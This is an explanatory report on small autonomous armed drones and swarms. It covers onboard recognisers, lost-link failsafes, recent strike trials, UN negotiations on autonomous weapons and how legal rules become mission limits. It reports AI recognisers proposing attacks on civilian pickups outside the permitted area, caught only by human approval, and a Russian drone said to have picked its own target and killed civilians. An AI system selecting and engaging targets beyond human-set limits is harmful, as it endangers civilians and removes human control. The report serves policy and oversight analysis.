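# Small autonomous drone swarms with onboard AI: failsafes, legal limits and how to verify them

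## Small autonomous drones, onboard inference and the kinds of limits

A small autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft, usually light enough for one person to carry, that can fly some or all of a task without a pilot steering it. Many now carry a computer that can recognise objects in the camera's images, which lets them keep working after losing radio contact. An armed drone that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening in those steps is an autonomous weapon system. Governments are negotiating rules on such weapons at the United Nations. A swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks and adjust to one another without anyone steering each one.

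Before launching such a drone, its operators can set mission limits on the area it may work in, the duration of the mission, the types of target and the number of engagements. A badly drawn limit is a minor problem while a pilot can correct it by radio. Once radio contact is lost, the limits are the only control left, so it matters a good deal whether the drone keeps to them.

### What a small drone carries

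The drone has a camera and a flight controller, which is a small computer running conventional code. The controller reads the motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the drone level and fly it to the requested point. Drones with AI add a separate processor that runs a trained neural network on the camera's pictures. This is called onboard inference because the network runs on the drone rather than on a remote computer. For each picture, the network lists the objects it detects, with a type (such as "truck"), a box marking the object's place in the picture and a confidence score for each. Ordinary software then acts on the list. This all has to happen fast. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account of one such drone by the Swedish company Scaleout, gives a target of 30 milliseconds per picture, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers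 60 centimetres.

Small drones normally only run a model in flight, while people retrain and approve models on the ground, according to Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, in the TechRadar interview *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* (2026). Researchers have built drones that learn on board, but Hellander thinks uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious assurance problems. The model therefore usually stays the same throughout a flight, so if it misidentifies an object at launch, it will probably keep doing so until the drone lands.

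The drone's available power limits how large that network can be. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) sorts drones by size. A drone about 50 centimetres across weighs a kilogram or more and draws at least 100 watts, and one about 25 centimetres across weighs half a kilogram and draws about 50 watts. A ten-centimetre "nano" drone weighs about ten grams and has about 5 watts in total. *Cloud to Edge* (2026), a benchmark of small computers, reports that a single data-centre graphics processor needs 300 to 380 watts or more, while boards suitable for a drone need 5 to 25 watts. One such processor would use at least six times the half-kilogram drone's total power, including what it needs to fly. The boards are also cheap. TechSpot, a technology news site, put the price of a palm-sized Nvidia Jetson Orin computer at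 $249 in 2025.

### Why jamming favours drones that need no link

Drones are useful to armies even without AI. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*), and the vast majority are far from autonomous. A pilot flies them by watching the video. Their weak point is the radio, because jamming can cut the connection between pilot and drone and block the satellite signals the drone uses to work out its position.

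Steckler describes two ways round this. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, who keeps full control over a link that radio jammers cannot disrupt. The alternative is a drone that navigates without satellites and makes its decisions on board. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, likewise attributes Russia's move beyond remote control to electronic warfare, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy attrition.

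A drone without a communications link cannot receive outside information, however good its chips are. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, pointed out in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that the data stored on a disconnected drone would be the sole basis for a decision to strike. If the enemy unit surrenders five minutes after the link is lost, or a bus pulls up beside it, the drone can detect the change only with its own camera.

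A drone has a lost link when it has had no valid contact with its operator for a set time. It then switches to a failsafe, a behaviour fixed in advance. Hellander lists the usual failsafes as continuing a bounded task, returning, holding or landing. Hellander also distinguishes operating without a connection, which is a matter of resilience, from operating without human authority, which Hellander described to TechRadar as "a policy, legal and ethical decision". A drone can operate without a connection and still be under human authority if a human has already decided what it will hit.

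### A target that a human marked, and a target that the drone picked

InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by the journalist Katrina Manson, gives a clear example of a human choosing the target. At a farm in Maryland, an operator for Auterion, an American company that makes drone software, enlarged the lead drone's picture of an old British tank, selected five patches of pixels on it, lifted a red safety cover and pressed a button. Five quadcopters flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank with chalk charges. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. The operator decided that the tank was the right target, and the software had to keep track of it. In The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*, Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, compared this arrangement to the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that steers itself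 after a soldier has picked the target.

A drone that picks its own target works from a description. Before launch, a human specifies an area, the kinds of object the drone may attack and perhaps an order of preference. The drone may then hit a vehicle that no human on the launching side has ever seen. Weapons that work this way predate the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. But the Harpy can identify a radar by its signal, which few other things resemble. Using a camera to distinguish a military truck from a civilian one is much less precise.

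In an arrangement between these, the software finds and selects a target and a human then approves or refuses it. A Pentagon official described the trials of Swarm Forge, an American programme for drone swarms, to Manson in these terms and called the human's position "on the loop". Others use that phrase for a human who only watches and can veto, so it is safer to ask what the human did than to rely on the phrase. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found similar ambiguity in Ukraine, which had no formal definition of autonomy and whose military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

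A Swarm Forge trial in June 2026 showed how much the approval step can matter. The drones had to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, and some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations. The official guessed that the recognisers had fallen back on earlier training to pick out white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. Human commanders refused the targets, and Manson describes nothing else that would have stopped the attack.

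The human approval step is technically easy to remove. Meier told Manson that a human commander currently always checks a target the AI has found, but that the technology can already run the whole sequence without a commander. Meier's position also seems to have changed. Meier had earlier told The Decoder of "serious concerns about anything more autonomous" than the Javelin model. In 2026, Meier wanted Auterion to be able to supply such a system if a customer asked, and called its use a political decision.

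### What has flown so far

On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding, Florida, one Auterion operator commanded three drones carrying live explosives, which struck three separate targets at the same time. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, according to Auterion (2026), so a human marked all three targets. The software navigated, kept the formation, stopped the drones from getting in each other's way and steered the final approach. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) attributes the "global first" label to the company. Manson reports that the targets were inflatable tanks, which the press release left out. The flight is decent evidence that one person can direct several armed drones at once, but it doesn't show whether the software can tell tanks from anything else, because the operator had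 already identified the targets.

In January 2026, Scaleout's drone flew over a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, Sweden. Its software found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew the drone to it and released an explosive charge. Humans defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but never took over, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report. The drone also relied on a map that humans had drawn, according to the headline of that report (Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

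The drone keeps applying the ranking during the flight, so if a higher-ranked object comes into view, it can switch targets without asking anyone. If it loses sight of its target, it flies towards the last known position and keeps looking. The humans at Karlskoga had therefore approved a rule for choosing targets inside a boundary, rather than an attack on that particular vehicle.

Scaleout's engineering account, published in February, and the press reports from September almost certainly describe the same trial. The February account describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga at −18 °C with a Jetson Orin Nano on board. Downing (2026) names the same processor in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, and Hellander gives the same temperature for Scaleout's public demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*,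 lists an "ALMA Demo" under Bofors's Winter Demo 2026. InternetUA's summary also calls the drone ALMA, dates the flight to January and places it at Karlskoga.

Some details do not match. Scaleout calls the aircraft an Airolit S1 and lists the target types as launcher, command and radar vehicles, not an engineering vehicle. More importantly, Scaleout says there was no network connection, while InternetUA's summary describes one throughout the exercise. Both could be true if the standby pilot had a working link that the onboard software did not use. In that case, the trial showed that the software can work without a link, but did not test what the drone does at the moment a link fails. Scaleout also flew only one drone, so the Karlskoga trial provides no evidence about swarms.

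Drone swarms have reached the front in Ukraine, in a modest form. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes software from the company Swarmer that one Ukrainian unit had used more than 100 times. The software is meant to handle up to 690 drones and had worked in tests with 25, but a typical mission uses three, one for reconnaissance and two for bombing. The human operator sets the target zone, marks targets in the reconnaissance drone's video, orders the strike and can abort it. The drones decide among themselves which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery charge and remaining munitions.

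Even this fairly conservative division of labour leaves the machines some control over attacks, which might matter legally. The drones keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed, so the number of attacks depends on the recognition software's output. The operator can transmit only once a minute, to give the enemy less to jam, so an order to abort may be delayed by nearly a minute.

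Auterion's drones are also used in combat in Ukraine, individually rather than in swarms. Meier says they have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes, hundreds of them with software that helps identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Manson that they could not comment.

A much bolder claim surfaced in August 2026 from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that in a one-off test, ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human in the final decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. It reports elsewhere that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage and that Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed, which is a reason to seek a second source before relying on his account.

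Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured Russian V2U drones found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need for control. In use, the drones pick targets alone and seem to stay in groups by recognising markings painted on each other. From this evidence, Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. What the crew sets before launch is unknown. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a trade-press account, reports that a different Russian type, a Molniya with a Jetson Orin on board, chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

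### How much AI fits on board

As far as anyone has described them, all these drones use narrow recognisers, networks that can identify a list of object types and little else. A general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots could in principle recognise much more of the scene, such as that the men around a truck are loading furniture. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines whether a small drone can carry such a model.

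Its answer is no, for now. Small models are quick but cannot handle many of the complex decisions of a real battlefield. Large models can reason about context, but they have not been shown to do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for much of what a drone does. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres while a model takes two seconds to answer. Large models also need too much memory, and a chip that is too heavy and draws too much power for a small airframe. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on a few large, expensive aircraft, or on drones that use remote computing power over a link, which exposes them to jamming again. Steckler reports a related gap for simple recognition models, which perform roughly 30 per cent worse in the versions that fit on small devices than in the laboratory. Steckler also works at GovAI, so the two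 papers are not independent.

GovAI forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier models will fit on most drones in "at least one to three years", if hardware constraints and the trend in model efficiency hold. This estimate covers only physical fit. Speed and reliability in flight would also have to improve, and GovAI does not promise that they will by then.

Two events suggest that the forecast date should be read as near. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass a drone-operation benchmark from the company Andon Labs, as Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*. This is an advance in skill but not in size, since a drone using Astra would have to reach it over a link. The start-up Scout AI, however, has already flown a drone with a mid-sized model on board. TechSpot reported that in a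 closed test in California, a planning model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) assigned tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and on the drone itself. At one byte per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 10 gigabytes.

GovAI also expects militaries to field less robust systems rather than wait for more robust ones, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians. So for the next year or two, the limits have to allow for a recogniser that can identify types of object but cannot interpret the situation. A safety argument of the form "this drone is too simple to do that" should have an expiry date.

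### Four places for a limit

A limit such as "Do not attack outside this valley" can affect a disconnected drone only if it exists somewhere in the machine, and there are four places to put it.

Before launch, the crew loads a mission file containing the boundary of the area, the start and end times, the permitted target types and the maximum number of engagements. A commander or legal adviser can read the file and change it for each flight. However, it limits the drones only if their software checks it at the right moment. In the June trial, the drones proposed the Chevrolets as targets even though they stood outside the designated area. The software may never have compared its proposals with the boundary, or it may have been going to do so later, just before an attack. Anyone who has to approve such a system would need to know which, and an outside observer cannot tell.

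Other limits are part of the learned model because nothing else on board can implement them. One example is "military vehicles only", which depends on the network's training to distinguish a military pickup from a farmer's. No line in the network states this rule, so an inspector has no line to check. The limit holds to the extent that the scene resembles the training images, so it may work quite differently in Maryland or Florida than in a desert where Hilux pickups are common.

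A runtime monitor is a separate program, small enough for engineers to check completely, that watches the learned software during flight and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. It works for limits on things a drone can measure or count, such as position, elapsed time and the number of attacks so far. It cannot recognise a farmer's pickup any better than the learned software can, and if jamming has corrupted the drone's position reading, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. The public accounts of the Florida, Karlskoga and Swarmer flights mention no such program, though the companies may have one and not advertise it.

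The last place to set limits is the hardware. An empty battery ends the flight whatever the software computes, and a munition that needs battery power to function can become inert when the charge runs out, which engineers call self-deactivation. A physical switch can keep a weapon unarmed until a person moves it. Missing parts also set limits, sometimes the wrong ones. The V2U lacks the components for operator control, so no one can call it back. Hardware limits are the hardest for faulty software to get around, but they are also the least responsive to circumstances. An empty battery brings a drone down wherever it is, even over a village.

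## Establishing what the law requires of the limits

A limit can work as designed and still be the wrong one, so whoever writes it has to start with the law. For an armed drone, this mainly means international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL's general rules on attacks apply to every weapon, but it has no rules written for drones or AI. Since 2014, governments have been discussing in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need additional rules.

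The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is the UN body that drafts possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, includes a reminder that IHL imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". So if a drone destroys an ambulance, the people who launched it may have broken the law. They can make no further decisions if the link fails after launch, so they have to satisfy the law in advance for everything the drone might do within its limits.

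### Three rules for a drone out of contact

Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. For a disconnected drone, the question is whether the object it hits will be a lawful target at the moment of impact, perhaps half an hour after a human last looked at the area.

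A lawful target can lose that status. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines military objectives as objects that contribute effectively to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Unlike a tank, which qualifies by its nature, a bus qualifies only through its use. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A recogniser trained to identify buses would output "bus" both times. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, also stops being a lawful target.

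Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A small drone cannot measure either side of this comparison. Its camera may detect people near a truck if they are outdoors, but the value of destroying the truck depends on the rest of the battle and can change during the mission. For example, destroying a third missile launcher may matter much less than destroying the first. So before launch, the commander has to ask how much harm the worst attack within the limits could do, and whether the advantage would justify it. Narrow limits make it possible to answer. A drone flying at 20 metres a second can cover 24 kilometres in 20 minutes, enough to leave an empty forest and pass over several villages, so a time limit without a geographic boundary does little to help the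 commander judge the worst case.

The rule on precautions applies to the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Once the link is lost, no human can cancel the attack, so it goes ahead unless a condition programmed into the software stops it.

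Much depends on what counts as "feasible". A commander may be unable to recall a drone because the enemy is jamming its radio, but the commander also chose that drone. If a fibre-optic one was available and would have done the job, the commander needs to justify not choosing it. Swarmer's users in Ukraine would similarly have to weigh the risk to civilians from a late order to abort against the protection they get from transmitting infrequently.

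### Which drones the UN text covers

The December draft's characterisation of a LAWS matches the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, and a weapon still falls within that definition if a human sets the target parameters beforehand.

On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the GGE adopted its final report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the characterisation. According to the machine transcript published by the United Nations, it depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the system still counts as a LAWS.

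The drone at Karlskoga therefore falls within the characterisation, because it selected one vehicle from several that matched its list. The drones at the Maryland farm are harder to classify. An operator had marked the tank, which suggests they are excluded. But Auterion says its software could also operate without a commander. If the test is what a drone is capable of, one carrying this software might count as a LAWS even on a mission where a human marks every target. Manufacturers who want to stay outside the characterisation would then have to remove the capability, since leaving it switched off may not be enough.

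### Five control measures and what became of them

Paragraph III.7 of the December draft lists five measures, A to E, through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control, so they were recommendations even then. The GGE's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, did not keep the list intact. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate regretted "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

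The most detailed comparison of the adopted report with the chair's draft of 5 June is Oh Se-jin's article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Anyone who has to apply the report's exact wording should take it from that document, because what delegates said about it is mostly paraphrase.

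Measure A is that states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, and that a human should assess the legal obligations, particularly those affected by how the system identifies, selects and engages targets. For a small drone, this means a named person approves the mission file and can explain why its limits satisfy the three rules. The principle probably survived in some form. A United Nations transcript records Peru's delegate praising the responsible chain of human control and command in the draft of 3 September, and the chair later listed responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements. The duty to have "due regard for ethical considerations" seems to have been dropped, since Cuba and Panama both named ethical considerations among the losses.

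Measure B comes closest to a specification. It says that those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and the draft calls for limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the system can undertake autonomously. 한겨레21 reports that the GGE deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Neither the article nor the delegations that complained about deletions listed the other three limits as deleted. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the GGE had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types, duration and scope.

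It is strange to drop the number of engagements, because it is the easiest of the four limits for a machine to track. It also limits the harm from an error in a way the other three cannot. A drone that misidentifies farm trucks could attack one or twenty of them while staying within a lawful area and time. If Swarmer's software failed to recognise that a target had been destroyed, a cap on attacks would stop the drones from continuing. A commander can still set a cap, and the duty to take precautions may well require one, but a lawyer can no longer cite an agreed UN text that recommends it.

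Under measure C, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Most small drones fly with a fixed model, so learning in flight is not the main concern. Ordinary software could also break this limit, for example by enlarging the search area after the drone loses sight of its target. The Karlskoga drone does not change its parameters when it switches to a higher-ranked vehicle, because it applies a ranking that humans approved.

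The evidence on whether measure C stayed in the report conflicts a little. Hours before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters a human had already authorised, which suggests the measure was still in the text that afternoon. But 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions, and France's delegate said the next week that the report did not include limits on a system modifying its mission parameters. The GGE most likely removed the measure in the final hours. Türkiye's statement still shows that even a state wary of new obligations described acceptable autonomy as autonomy within parameters a human had set.

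Under Measure D, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" means that either is enough. An operator cannot remotely deactivate a drone that is out of contact, so such a drone can meet the measure only through a mechanism that works on its own, of the kind that rules on mines and cluster munitions already use. Russia's V2U, which no one can call back, would depend entirely on such a mechanism.

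On 1 September, the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged delegates that day to keep it, in a statement published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). No delegation is on record at the preparatory meeting as regretting its removal, which is some reason to think it survived, but not proof.

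Measure E would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", to reduce the risk to civilians. The perimeter overlaps with the geographical scope in measure B. The restriction to military objects had disappeared by the July draft, and the ICRC protested the omission in August. The ICRC takes "military objects" to mean objectives that are military by nature, which is much narrower than everything the law allows a commander to attack.

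### The arguments over the other deletions

The GGE also dropped a prohibition close to the purpose of all these limits. The December draft barred states from using LAWS if they could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as IHL requires. Israel wanted to delete "anticipate" and keep "limit". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on the attacker being able to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the paragraph redundant because another already said that states may use LAWS only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the paragraph had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

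Israel has a point about the wording, because "anticipate" does not appear in the clause of Additional Protocol I that classes as indiscriminate any attack by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. But in practice it is hard to see how a commander could limit the effects of a disconnected drone without anticipating them, because the commander cannot intervene later. The deletion also leaves the protocol's older prohibition in place for its parties, which do not include the United States, Israel or Türkiye. Customary law binds those three states too, but they do not all agree on its content, and Türkiye expressly declined to accept the GGE's formulations as settled custom.

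The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" were deleted, according to 한겨레21. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as traceability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Moon A-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the sessions, said the deletion weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident. This seems especially serious for small drones. If an army loses contact with a drone and then loses the drone, it has no account of the attack unless someone required a record that would survive the drone's loss.

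On 3 September, the chair had removed another paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The chair also removed a recommendation to review modified weapons, a topic that France and the United States both said still needed work.

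States also had a long dispute over word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgement" in the adopted report. Portugal and Pakistan, among others, feared that the new order would allow control without human involvement. Pakistan had earlier distinguished the two ideas. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. This distinction is more useful than either phrase for a drone out of contact, because a human can exercise judgement before launch, but only limits set in advance can give effect to that judgement afterwards.

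### What the ICRC and the main groups of states want

The ICRC wants two rules beyond existing IHL. Its proposed text would prohibit weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The working paper gives three reasons for this prohibition. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It expects police and security forces to adopt anti-personnel versions, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals.

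Its other rule would restrict LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. These are much less likely than a bus or a house to have become civilian by the time of the strike. The rule would also make target recognition easier. Nobody could send an autonomous drone against pickups that soldiers happen to be using, so a drone like those in the June trial of Swarm Forge should have had no category that could include a white Chevrolet. But the rule would considerably restrict the use of LAWS, because armies and armed groups routinely travel in civilian vehicles, and a commander may lawfully attack vehicles used that way. The rule also wouldn't settle proportionality, because a drone that attacks a tank parked beside a school may still cause excessive civilian harm.

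The states seeking a treaty generally think these questions are ready to be negotiated. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the group and says they wanted to finish negotiating within a year. Austria argued in September that national approaches would otherwise multiply and undermine the law, and that more discussion would resolve nothing. New Zealand wanted common obligations and standards. Singapore shares the aspiration but thinks a premature treaty would achieve little if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join. This objection is hard to answer within the CCW because decisions there need consensus, so the same states can also block treaty negotiations entirely.

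The United States wants to keep working out how existing IHL applies. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate argued that the legal and technical questions need more detail and that the technology is changing quickly. During the GGE's last week, the American delegation had also stressed that states belong to different treaties, so a text that presents something as law must be accurate for all of them.

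Russia accepts that IHL applies in full to LAWS, sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and expects LAWS to reduce some of the harm of war. It calls human control an important element of compliance but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The V2U is an awkward example for this position because, if Bondar is right about it, any human control ends at launch.

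A state that takes the general rules seriously cannot launch a disconnected drone without limiting where it goes, how long it flies and what it attacks, because otherwise nobody could assess the attack beforehand. Russia and the United States can therefore reasonably argue that the law already covers these weapons. But the general rules give no figures. One army might accept ten minutes over an empty road and another three hours over a town, each believing it had taken all feasible precautions. The treaty states are right that only more specific rules would narrow that gap.

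### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November, the parties settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

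The experts will continue drafting until 2028. The conference left it to them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Guardian's report emphasised Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to both American and Russian opposition. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

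For a drone that an army fields in 2027, the binding international law is general IHL and any other treaties its state has joined. The GGE's elements are guidance. A state can set a maximum number of attacks for its own drones without consensus in Geneva, so a procurement officer can still write all five of the December measures into a contract, including the ones that diplomats deleted, and there are good reasons to do so.

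### The American directive

The United States has had national rules on autonomy in weapon systems since 2012. These rules, set out in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, bind the Pentagon's own forces and contractors. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each target.

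It is more concrete about limits, requiring testing to show that a system completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A disconnected drone cannot get that input, so it has to stop when it reaches its time limit or boundary.

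The directive has a separate rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If an uncrewed aircraft carrying such a weapon loses contact, it must not select and engage any target or specific group of targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. This rule would have allowed Auterion's drones at the Maryland farm to continue towards the marked tank through jamming, but not to switch to a better target nearby. A drone with Karlskoga's ranking rule could not qualify as semi-autonomous, because it switches between vehicles that no human has selected individually.

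The United States allows autonomous weapons, but unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve each one twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. These rules come from the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and designers should check for later amendments before relying on them.

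## Sorting legal rules into machine limits and human decisions

Suppose an army wants to send 12 small drones against armoured vehicles in a place where jamming will cut their link to the crew. The mission file lets them operate for 20 minutes in a 3-by-2-kilometre rectangle, attack one class of armoured vehicle and carry out at most four engagements in total. This hypothetical file contains all four limits from measure B of the December draft, with specific values that a reviewer can question.

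For each rule in the law of armed conflict, the reviewer has to ask whether the drone can sense the facts the rule depends on, whether anyone can write the rule as a test with a yes or no answer, and whether engineers can check that test before use. If all three answers are yes, the rule can become a machine limit. Otherwise, a human has to make the decision. Since nobody can reach these drones after launch, the human must decide beforehand or choose another weapon.

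### Which rules a drone can apply

The area limit qualifies as a machine limit. If x and y are the drone's distances in metres east and north of the rectangle's south-west corner, the drone is inside when x is between 0 and 3,000 and y is between 0 and 2,000. Engineers can test points on both sides of every edge, and can also prove that the code gives the right answer for every point. The drone's position estimate may still be wrong, but that is a fault in the measurement, not the rule.

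A list of protected sites passes too, as long as it is current. The software only has to compare the place it is about to attack with stored coordinates, not recognise a hospital. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that NATO's targeting staff keep a no-strike list of this kind and that the alliance's doctrine allows for the list to change during an operation. Engineers can check the comparison months ahead, but somebody has to check the list on the day of the attack, because a field hospital that moved into a school that morning will be missing from the previous week's version. A building's absence from the list doesn't make it a lawful target.

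The duty to verify a target is harder to assign to either the machine or a human. Software can test whether the recogniser's confidence score exceeds a threshold, but the law doesn't set a number. Sari found that the British military manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", Norway's requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and the French and Spanish manuals use a standard of reasonable certainty. Choosing the threshold is therefore a legal decision, and a named person should make it.

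The rule on surrender can't be made a machine limit because the drone can't sense what the rule depends on. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that the law recognises no single way of surrendering. France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help. A sharper camera would help only a little, because the meaning of a gesture depends on what is happening around it.

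Restricting the 12 drones to attacking vehicles avoids much of this problem, but a crew may climb out and surrender beside its vehicle. The army could add a cruder and stricter rule, such as forbidding attacks while the camera detects any person outside a vehicle. The software would not need to determine why the person was there. The rule would sometimes protect soldiers whom the law allows the army to attack, a trade-off worth considering. It would not protect a wounded driver still inside the vehicle.

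Proportionality cannot be turned into a machine limit, even if the drone has excellent sensors. Estimating the harm to civilians is only one part of the judgement, as the philosopher Zając notes. The commander then has to weigh that harm against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes many targeting rules as open-textured, with a "reasonable commander" as the standard. Two reasonable commanders can disagree about the same attack, so engineers would have no agreed set of right answers for testing a proportionality program.

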